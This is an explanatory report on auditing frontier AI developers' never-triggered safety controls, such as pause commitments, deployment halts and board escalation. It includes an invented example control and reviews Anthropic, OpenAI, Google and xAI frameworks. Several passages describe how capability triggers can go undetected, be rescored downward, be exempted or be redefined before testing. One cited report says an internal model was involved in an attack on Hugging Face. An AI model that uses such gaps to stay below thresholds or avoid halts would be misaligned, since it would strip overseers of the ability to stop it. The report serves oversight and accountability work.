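# Auditing AI safety controls that have never been triggered

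## What a dormant control is and why ordinary audit tests do not work on it

A dormant control is a safeguard that acts only when a stated condition occurs, and for which nobody has recorded an occurrence. Companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a number of these controls, such as promises to stop training a model, withdraw it from customers or alert the board of directors if it turns out to have a specified dangerous ability. The condition is called the trigger, and a demand is an occasion on which the trigger occurs and the control has to act.

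Auditors usually test a control by sampling the occasions on which it should have worked and counting how often it did. A control that has never been needed has no such occasions to sample. An auditor could truthfully report finding no failures, but the same would be true of a control that will fail the first time it is needed.

### How auditors normally test a control

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make it likelier that an organisation meets its objectives. A sentence in a policy is not an action, so on this definition an audit should cover the arrangements that would carry it out. Assurance is a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence in such arrangements, made after comparing them with set criteria. Internal audit provides this assurance from within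 the organisation, independently of the managers concerned and with a direct line to the board.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace internal auditing to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. They found little evidence that assurance at AI developers yet covers compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Outside evaluators at these developers mostly examine specific abilities and safeguards of individual models.

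Auditors ask separately whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. The usual definitions come from *AS 2201*, a financial auditing standard issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it does operate as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. For example, a company may require a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000. If staff can avoid this rule by splitting an $18,000 payment into two of $9,000, the design is faulty, even if managers sign every payment that requires approval. If staff can't split payments but managers sign only when they remember to, the control is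 well designed but doesn't operate effectively.

Firms that process other companies' data buy audit reports based on the same distinction between design and operation. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* (2022), a "type 1" report covers the description of the system and the design of its controls, and a "type 2" report also covers their operation.

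To test a control's design, the PCAOB ordinarily accepts a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books and questions staff at each important step. To test its operation, the PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually give. From least to most, they are inquiry (asking people), observation of the control at work, inspection of the documents it leaves behind, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. OMB (2005), the US budget office's guide for federal agencies, ranks observation above inspection. Both bodies hold that inquiry alone is not enough.

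When a control leaves a record each time it runs, auditors sample the records. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations from the prescribed control that the auditor could accept without lowering their assessment of the control. If that rate is 5% and the auditor examines 60 items and finds no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low.

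A control that fails 5% of the time gets through one item without a deviation with probability 0.95, and through 60 independent items with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a control that bad would rarely produce a clean sample of 60. Two deviations in 60 items give a sample rate of 3.3%, which is still under the tolerable rate. But a control with a true failure rate of 5% would produce two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time, and the PCAOB's example treats two deviations as possibly too risky to accept.

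Auditors take smaller samples when a control runs less often. OMB's example sample sizes are 45 items for a recurring control, 30 for a daily one, 10 for a weekly one, 3 for a monthly one, 2 for a quarterly one and 1 for an annual one. The US housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2024), suggests at least 20 items from a population of 100 to 199, 10 from 50 to 99, 5 from 20 to 49, and fewer than 5 from anything smaller. An annual control runs once a year, so OMB's sample of 1 is the whole population, and OMB lists no sample size for a control that did not run.

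### What happens when there is nothing to sample

With no items, the calculation above becomes 0.95⁰, which is 1. A control that fails 5% of the time is therefore certain to have a clean record over no demands. The same is true of a control that always fails, so the empty record can't rule out any failure rate.

The other usual audit tests work little better. Auditors can ask people what they would do, but inquiry is the weakest kind of evidence. They cannot observe a control that is not running. They can inspect the policy to assess the control's design, but they will find no notices, approvals or shutdown records. They cannot re-perform a decision that nobody has had to make unless they supply an artificial input, which would be an experiment on the control rather than a check of its history. A longer audit period helps only if something that should trigger the control happens in the added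 months.

The proper finding for a dormant control is non-occurrence, meaning that no demand arose in the period, so the auditor could not test its operation. This does not mean the control is ineffective. The PCAOB has auditors ordinarily count a selected item as a deviation if they cannot examine it, for example because the papers are missing, but a dormant control has no items to select. Strike Graph's *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a compliance-software vendor's help page, describes how data-security auditors regularly encounter this situation with breach procedures, which a company may have written and even rehearsed without ever suffering a breach.

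An auditor can still carry out half of the operating test on a dormant control, because whether a person has the authority and competence to perform it can be checked at any time. Auditors also do not always rely on sampling. The PCAOB accepts that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence of performance, and auditors already base their conclusions about those controls on other evidence.

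### Promises written for conditions that have not arisen

Most of the dormant controls at AI developers come from frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called their common form "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will if necessary delay deployment or development until it does. His example of a "tripwire" capability is the ability to guide a malicious actor to a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has that ability may deploy it only where a determined actor would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer can do neither,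 Karnofsky thinks it will probably have to pause development once warning signs appear.

Controls of this form are dormant partly by design. Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about whether severe AI risks are imminent can still agree on what should follow if certain situations arise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI builds in dormancy by requiring developers to define at least one tier of systemic risk that their model has not reached. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes this requirement in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

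Three types of promise matter here:

- A pause commitment is a promise to stop or delay training or deployment if a stated condition occurs. Meta's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has one for the development of any model that reaches its critical risk threshold and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate.
- A deployment halt is the narrower promise to keep a model from users, or withdraw it. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks.
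- A board escalation is a duty to put a matter before the board, or one of its committees, within a set time of some event. The EU code has a looser relative of this: signatories must report the results of their risk-management assessments to the board or an equivalent body, as Gomez and colleagues describe it.

Of the twelve published policies METR counted, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Six had both, and only Cohere's had neither.

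A halt can stay dormant even at a developer that regularly uses its framework. Gomez and colleagues report that recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the developers responded with stronger protections, as their frameworks required. A halt is usually required only when a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards are not ready.

### The example control

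The rest of this report uses an invented control as its example. A developer runs a hazardous-capability test on its models. If a model scores 50% or more, staff must tell the safety lead within 4 hours, tell the board's safety committee within 24 hours, and stop external deployment within 72 hours. All three deadlines count from the result. In the audit year, the developer tested eight models, the highest score was 41%, and it did not halt any deployment.

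Because the clocks start together, the committee has at least 48 hours' notice before the stop deadline. If each period had started when the previous one ended, the stop could have come as late as hour 100.

The rule is simpler than most real ones. It depends only on a score, with no exception for a developer that has good safeguards ready, whereas METR found that most frameworks, apart from those of xAI and Magic, do not rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A numerical trigger makes the audit easier to follow, but it also introduces a gap between the score and what it is meant to measure, which is whether the model has the hazardous ability.

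### The links of a dormant control

In practice, the control is a chain of steps rather than a single thing that works or fails, and there is evidence from the audit year about some of those steps.

| Link | In the example control | What the audit year left behind |
|---|---|---|
| The condition occurs | A model scores 50% or more | Eight scores, none above 41% |
| Someone detects it | Staff compare the score with the 50% line | Eight comparisons to check |
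| Someone reports it | The safety lead hears within 4 hours, the committee within 24 | Nothing |
| Someone decides | A person with authority accepts the result and orders the stop; the rule does not identify who | Nothing |
| Staff carry out the action | External deployment ends within 72 hours | Nothing |
| The action holds | The model stays unavailable to outside users | Nothing |
| A rule governs its end | The rule contains no condition for resuming | Nothing |

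The detection link is not really dormant, because staff ran the test eight times and had to compare each result with the line. The auditor can examine all eight comparisons, as with any control that runs a few times a year. But this evidence is one-sided because every result was below the line. An employee who had never heard of the 50% rule would also have handled them correctly, by doing nothing.

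There is no record of any kind for the links from reporting onwards, and every link has to work for the control to work. The PCAOB has auditors treat controls that are necessary in combination as one procedure and count a deviation in any of them against the whole. If detection, reporting, decision, execution and holding each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five work together about 77% of the time. The links are unlikely to be independent, since pressure to keep a profitable model on sale would affect the decision, the execution and the holding at once, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 77%. Still, assurance that each link "almost always" works is much weaker than assurance that the whole control does.

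The rule for ending a halt is easy to leave out because it matters only after the rest of the control has worked. Without it, a developer could comply with the example control by stopping for one afternoon and resuming before fixing the problem.

### Three meanings of "never fired"

When a developer's staff tell an auditor that a control has never fired, any of three things may have happened, and all three leave the list of halts empty.

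The condition may never have arisen. In the example, this would mean that all eight models really did score below 50% and no other model was due for the test, so nothing should have triggered the control. Only this case is what auditors call non-occurrence.

The condition may also have arisen without anyone noticing. A scoring error may have turned a 53% into a 35%, or one team may have run the test on a ninth model and never entered the result. In either case the control broke at the detection link, and the list of halts cannot show it. Similarly, the sampling standard explains that confirming the receivables a company has recorded will not reveal the ones it left out. The auditor has to start from a source that would include the missing items, much as the PCAOB suggests looking through shipping documents for sales that were never recorded. A ninth model that nobody tested is harder to classify.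 Without a score, the trigger did not occur under the letter of the rule, but the rule's purpose failed just as badly as if staff had misread a result.

The third possibility is that someone noticed the condition and did not act on it. Staff may have seen a 52%, decided that the test was too generous, rerun it and kept the lower number. Or the safety lead may have heard in time, but a senior executive asked for another week. *AU-C Section 940* (2019), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), lists collusion and improper management override among the inherent limitations of internal control over financial reporting. In these cases the control was needed once and failed, so it is no longer dormant, even if the records show it as never triggered. The auditor can also reach a conclusion more easily, since the PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude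 that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

In the example, the absence of a halt does not help to choose between these histories, but the 41% does, provided that the developer ran every test it should have and the eight scores are the ones the models actually got.

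## Checking that the trigger was really never met

To find out why a developer's list of halts is empty, an auditor has to reconstruct the year from other sources. The auditor lists every occasion when the trigger could have been met, compares the developer's register of tests with logs that other people keep, and recomputes the results nearest the threshold. The auditor also looks for near misses, interviews staff, and reads every version of the rule that was in force that year.

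### Listing the occasions

An auditor should list every model and date for which the rule required a comparison with the threshold. Counting only launches will miss some of them. Until February 2026, Anthropic worked under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which required a full capability assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this description if its performance on relevant tests had improved at least as much as it would have from a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and better prompting methods had accumulated.

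The six-month condition can make an old model due for testing even if the developer has released nothing new. The fourfold condition compares a model's effective compute with that of the last model to get a full assessment. Suppose a developer builds a model with 3 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, which is too little to require an assessment, and then another with 3 times as much again. The second model has 9 times the effective compute of the last assessed model and needs an assessment, but an auditor who compares each model only with its predecessor would miss this.

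Updates to existing products belong on the list too. Gallagher, writing for the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update materially increases a model's performance. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on a new model during that week. She may be wrong, but Google's deployment log would show which model it was running on. An auditor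 working only from a list of product names would not think to check.

A developer can also exempt a model from the rule. According to Gallagher, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. An auditor should list every exemption with its date and reason. An exemption granted after the developer has seen the score is hard to distinguish from ignoring the trigger.

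### Comparing the list with independent logs

The auditor should take each model that appears in the logs and check that it is in the register, as in a search for unrecorded sales. The best logs are those kept by people with no stake in the test results, such as the computing cluster's schedule, the storage records for model weights, model access lists, and the release log.

Models that only staff use are the most likely to be missing from the register, because they never go through a public launch. Published reports won't include all of them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), periodic Risk Reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that its risks could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Internal monitoring may help more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system that covers all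 internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through standard software. An auditor could check the register against that system's logs, but would need another source for models that staff ran through their own software.

In the example control, the release log contains nine models and the register contains eight. Staff have been using the ninth internally, and nobody ever tested it. The rule has no exception for internal models, so the test was required. If the model had scored 50% or more, the 72-hour deadline would not have applied, because it covers only external deployment, but staff would still have had to tell the safety lead and the board's committee.

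### Recomputing the nearest results

The auditor then recalculates the highest scores from the raw answers. Arithmetic errors are easy to find this way, but scores also depend on choices about how to run the test, and two honest teams could choose differently.

One of these choices is how to count refusals. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide what the model can do. A model that answered 41 of 100 questions correctly and refused 9 would score 50%. Another choice is the number of attempts. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks for the model to break into, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try would pass about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), compared with 5% if it had only one try.

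Developers sometimes report weaknesses of this kind themselves. In notes on its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. It also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes testing worse.

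In the example, the developer got its 41% by running the model without tools. The auditor asks for a rerun with web search and code execution, which a real user could give the model, and the score rises to 47%. The rule does not specify which way to run the test. Anthropic's version 2.2 was clearer, since it required assessors to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from additional software, fine-tuning and expert prompting. By that standard, 47% is the relevant figure.

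A score of 47% is still below the 50% trigger, but it is much less reassuring than 41%. On a 100-question test, a model that would get half of all such questions right in the long run would score 41 or less in only about 4% of runs, but 47 or less in about 31%. So a model that scores 47% has not met the trigger, but it may well have the ability that the test is meant to measure. The auditor should also ask for every run of the test, because the register won't show whether the developer ran it several times and registered only one result.

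The same problem applies to the other seven models. If tools added six points to each score, none of them would score above 47%, but tools may help some models more than others. A model that scored 38% without tools would need to gain 12 points to reach the threshold, and the auditor can't rule that out without rerunning the model with tools.

### Near misses and interviews

A near miss is a result that came close to the trigger, or one that led staff to argue about whether it counted. Near misses are useful because they leave records even when no halt has occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes the model as very capable in cybersecurity but below the "High" level of OpenAI's framework. Its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was stronger, but OpenAI later explained that it fell short because it could not operate consistently enough. GPT-5.3-Codex then passed the thresholds on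 all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. An auditor could ask how close the two earlier decisions were, who made them, and whether anybody disagreed.

Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, but they can help the auditor decide which documents to request. Interviewees should include people who ran the tests, people who maintain the computing systems, and some former staff. Useful questions are concrete, such as which models they used at work, whether anyone reran a test after seeing the result, and whether they ever expected a report to go to the board and it did not. The auditor should also read any complaints. Anthropic, for instance, gives its board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of its policy, including those it has not substantiated.

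### Reading every version of the rule

A developer can avoid a trigger by changing the rule before the test, even if it reads every result correctly. If the example developer expected its next model to score 55%, it could raise the threshold to 60% a month before the test, and its list of halts would truthfully remain empty. The list could also stay empty if the developer narrowed what counts as a qualifying score, weakened the safeguard that the threshold calls for, or turned the duty into a recommendation. Auditors therefore need every version of the rule, with its dates, and should compare each result with each version.

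Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case to practise on because the company publishes the policy's versions and a change log. The table shows one threshold, for models that can automate AI research, from version 2.2 to 3.4.

| Version | In force from | Threshold for automating AI research | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | First level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Second level: it can dramatically speed up the scaling of AI | Anthropic narrows the set of insiders its security must withstand |
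| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Anthropic drops the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's help | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change recorded | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, may request outside review of Risk Reports |
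| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change recorded | Anthropic rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much | Risk Reports describe the position up to 30 days before publication |

Version 2.2 kept the capability thresholds but relaxed a safeguard. Security at ASL-3, Anthropic's third level of protection, no longer had to prevent theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, so theft by a few employees mattered less. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3. The old policy required stronger restrictions when the safeguards were not ready, so relaxing a safeguard also made those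 restrictions less likely.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a note on Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model. It had determined that the model did not cross the first research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case showing how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. As a precaution, it had already written a report on sabotage risks. On 24 February, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, notes that Anthropic no longer commits to writing such a case, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

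The dates don't prove that one event caused the other, and work on version 3.0 had begun a year earlier, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. But an auditor could report only that Anthropic determined that no model had crossed the first research threshold by 10 February, and that the threshold ceased to exist on 24 February. The auditor could not report that no model had crossed it in 2026.

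Version 3.4 made a subtler change. Suppose that AI progress without help from AI would now run at half its fastest past rate, and that AI tools bring it back up to that rate. Progress is then double what it would otherwise have been, which satisfies the rate test in version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the past record, so its test is not met. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall rate could be a reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That argument is reasonable, and the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

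Not every revision runs in that direction. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The later wording includes damage comparable to COVID-19, which widens the threshold, but requires that the model substitute for a world-leading specialist, which probably narrows it. Anthropic does not name a model as the reason for any revision in its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.4, so an auditor would need the company's internal test results from the time of each revision to see what it knew when it made the change.

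### The argument over dropping the pause

The largest change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic stopped promising to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so if one responsible developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It now commits to a short list of plans whatever its competitors do, and recommends the more demanding measures to the whole industry.

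Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), where he writes that he never saw a unilateral pause as a main goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, and he thinks they did so when the target was ambitious but achievable, as with protections against misuse for weapons. He thinks the security that the next level seemed to require was out of reach without a pause that might last years.

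Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have worked as an alarm. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this uncertain position, where a developer that paused alone would look alarmist and its rivals would gain.

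For an auditor, the most important part of Karnofsky's argument is how the old policy affected testing. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he is a senior insider describing a motive to find that the trigger had not been met, during the same months in which the company found that it had not. That motive is a good reason both to change the policy and to recompute the results obtained under the old one.

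Critics mostly object that Anthropic let people rely on the promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post lists more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and calls the change a meaningful breach of a promise. The commenter had also predicted that Anthropic would rewrite its security requirements before it had to meet them. Karnofsky anticipated the objection, arguing that the policy always allowed revision, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. Gallagher sees the change as the predictable result of letting companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance.

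Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than others, however, because they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and because the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They therefore doubted the control's operating effectiveness before it had ever been used. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody would keep.

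### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

People sometimes disagree about whether the trigger was met even when they have the same test results. In February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first launch with that classification. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project claimed that this classification should have required further safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. The claim matters legally because a California law, SB 53, has since January 2026 required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it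 had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

OpenAI's defence depends on how its framework is interpreted. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a High-cyber model needs the safeguards. The company wrote that it meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified it before the release.

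Even on OpenAI's reading, whether the trigger was met depends on the standard of proof. OpenAI treated the cybersecurity ability as present because it could not rule it out, but treated the autonomy ability as absent because the model had not demonstrated it. It conceded that it had no robust test for autonomy. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, the safeguards would probably have been required.

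The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI found signs of improved long-horizon autonomy in the simulated attacks, and US government testers found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, and accepted that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

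To settle the dispute, an auditor would need documents that OpenAI has and the public mostly does not:

- the framework in force on the day staff first used the model, with earlier drafts and any discussion of the disputed clause
- a dated record of when somebody at OpenAI first noticed the ambiguity, which the system card places only "recently"
- the Safety Advisory Group's papers and minutes, including any dissent, and the full internal report on safeguards
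- the proxy evaluations of autonomy, with raw results and any pass mark that OpenAI set before running them
- a list of the safeguards that were running when internal use began.

The drafts are the most important evidence of what the rule required in February, which clearer wording adopted later cannot settle. If they show that OpenAI always meant both conditions to apply, the auditor still has to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. If they show that High cyber ability was meant to be enough, the trigger was met in early 2026 and the control did not act as written. If the drafts don't settle the question, the auditor should report the trigger as disputed.

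The question came up again in July 2026 at a higher threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts thought an internal OpenAI model involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had met the framework's "Critical" criteria for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. An auditor who found no Critical classification in the register for that month would have to ask whether anyone had assessed the model against those criteria and, if so, to see the assessment.

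### What can be said about the example

These checks support only part of the developer's claim that the halt rule never applied. None of the eight registered scores reached 50%, and the model with the highest registered score got 47% when it was rerun with tools. The other seven haven't been rerun with tools, so the auditor can't rule out that one of them would score above 47%.

The auditor can say only that the ninth model's test was due and nobody ran it. That is a failure to detect, whatever the model would have scored. If the developer still has the weights, it can run the test now. A result below 50% would support a finding that no demand arose from that model. A result of 50% or more would mean that staff had been using a model with a triggering score, and that the rule had failed before anyone could report it. For now, the auditor can't report that the trigger was never met during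 the year.

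## Testing whether the control would work as written

A design test checks whether a control would meet its objective if everyone followed the documents exactly. An auditor can carry it out in full on a dormant control because it doesn't require the control to have been triggered. The auditor gathers the rule and every document it relies on, such as the test procedure, the board committee's terms of reference, the deployment team's instructions and the customer contracts. They ask the same questions about each part of the control, and trace an invented case through the documents to find any point where it can't proceed.

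The auditor also has to know what the control is for. The example control might exist to keep a hazardous model away from the public, or to keep anyone from using it. It covers only external deployment, so it can't achieve the second aim even if people follow it perfectly.

### The questions

For each link, the auditor asks:

- Can staff measure the condition, and would two competent teams agree on whether it had occurred?
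- Who has to take the step, by name or by post, and who takes it when that person is away?
- How long do they have, and what starts the clock?
- What happens if the time runs out and nobody has decided?
- Who can cancel or postpone the step, and do they have to record a reason?
- Which models, users and activities does the action cover?
- What ends the action, and who decides that it can end?

For an untried control, the most important question is probably what happens when nobody decides. People who see a trigger for the first time are likely to doubt it and to want another test or opinion before doing something expensive. If the rule has no default, the model usually keeps running while they argue. Many promises to halt AI development work like a train's emergency brake, which someone has to pull, rather than a dead man's handle, which stops the train when the driver lets go.

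A test score triggers the example control, but the rule doesn't specify how to run the test, and tools added six points to one model's score. The rule also doesn't specify when a score becomes a "result". All three deadlines count from the result, so a team that took a week to check a score of 52% before calling it final would push the deadlines back a week, arguably without breaking the rule. Counting from the first complete score, checked or not, would make the deadlines harder to delay.

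The rule makes "staff" responsible for reporting the score, so each person who sees it may assume that a colleague has already reported it. The rule specifies who must be told the result but not who must order the stop. The board's safety committee could reasonably treat the notice as information rather than a request for a decision.

The rule also has no default, so if 72 hours pass without an order, the developer has broken its rule but the model is still available to customers. The rule doesn't give anyone the power to override it, but a chief executive usually has general authority over products, and the auditor should assume that authority extends to the halt unless the rule limits it. Some power to override is sensible, because tests do produce false alarms. It is safer to give that power to someone who isn't responsible for the model's sales, and to require a written reason for every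 use.

### Following one case through the papers

Suppose the developer finishes training a model on day 0. Staff start using it that day, and the safety team starts the hazardous-capability test, which takes 10 days. The rule doesn't require the test to finish before release, so on day 5 the developer gives the model to a few customers. At 6 p.m. on day 10, a Friday, the test produces a score of 56%.

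The auditor asks each person named in the documents what they would do next in this case and which document tells them to do it. The safety lead has to hear by 10 p.m. on Friday. The test procedure tells staff to email the safety lead but doesn't name a deputy. The board's committee has to hear by 6 p.m. on Saturday, but its terms of reference require three working days' notice of a meeting, so it can't meet before Wednesday, day 15.

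External deployment has to stop by 6 p.m. on Monday, day 13. Under the deployment team's instructions, only the head of product can withdraw a model, and only with the committee's approval if customers are paying for it. If everyone follows the documents, the stop can't happen until Wednesday, two days late. Each document is reasonable on its own, so the auditor finds the conflict only by working through all of them on a single timeline.

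Even if the developer fixes that conflict, customers will have had the model for 8 days and staff for 13 by the time use is halted. The test takes up 10 of those 13 days, and the rule sets no deadline for it. Cutting the 72-hour deadline to 24 hours would bring the halt forward only from day 13 to day 11. The developer would reduce that exposure much more by finishing the test sooner, or by keeping the model out of use until it had a score.

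Staff could also keep using the model after the halt. If the developer had waited for the score before giving the model to customers, there would be no external deployment to stop. The developer would comply with its halt rule on day 13 by doing nothing, and a model with a triggering score would stay in daily use inside the company.

Anthropic has adopted a rule that deals with part of this problem. It will not use a new frontier model for research on future models for the first 14 days after training it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (November 2026). The wait is the default, so nobody has to detect anything for it to take effect. In the example, a 14-day wait would leave 4 days after the end of the test, which is enough for all three deadlines. However, the rule covers only research on future models, so staff could still use the model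 for other work unless a different rule prevented it.

The auditor would report the example control's design as faulty if its objective is to limit exposure to a hazardous model. If the objective is only to withdraw such a model from the public within three days of a result, the design comes much closer to meeting it, and the main faults are the missing decision-maker and the conflict over who can approve a withdrawal.

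### Three published rules

Developers' texts differ widely on these questions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a halt on further development of models at its highest risk level, Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) includes a promise to delay development while Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a rule for pausing an activity when an alert from its monitoring system can't be explained in time.

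| | Halt at the Critical level | Delay while in the lead | 30-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the Critical level, on the judgement of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past its threshold for automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | The monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary |
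| Who decides | The chief executive or someone they designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The safety, security and research teams |
| Deadline | None | None | 30 minutes |
| If nobody decides | No stated default | No stated default | The teams are expected to pause |
| Who can override | The board can reverse a decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| What it covers | Further development | AI development and deployment | The activity behind the alert |
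| What ends it | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of the lead | Not stated |

### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. Two honest teams could easily disagree about words such as "many" and "novel". OpenAI sets pass marks in advance for its automated tests but uses them only as indicators. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes a judgement based on all the evidence.

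That group advises OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints its members and chair, makes all the final decisions, and can make them without the group's participation. OpenAI writes that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The leadership can therefore order an urgent halt without waiting for the group, but it can also reject a halt that the group recommends.

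OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decision or require a different course. An auditor would count this as a strength of the design because someone other than the chief executive can insist on a halt. But the board can use this power only if it knows about the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and ask for reports, but the framework sets no deadline for the leadership to tell the committee or the board that a model may be Critical. The fast track for risks that develop quickly doesn't specify a number of hours either.

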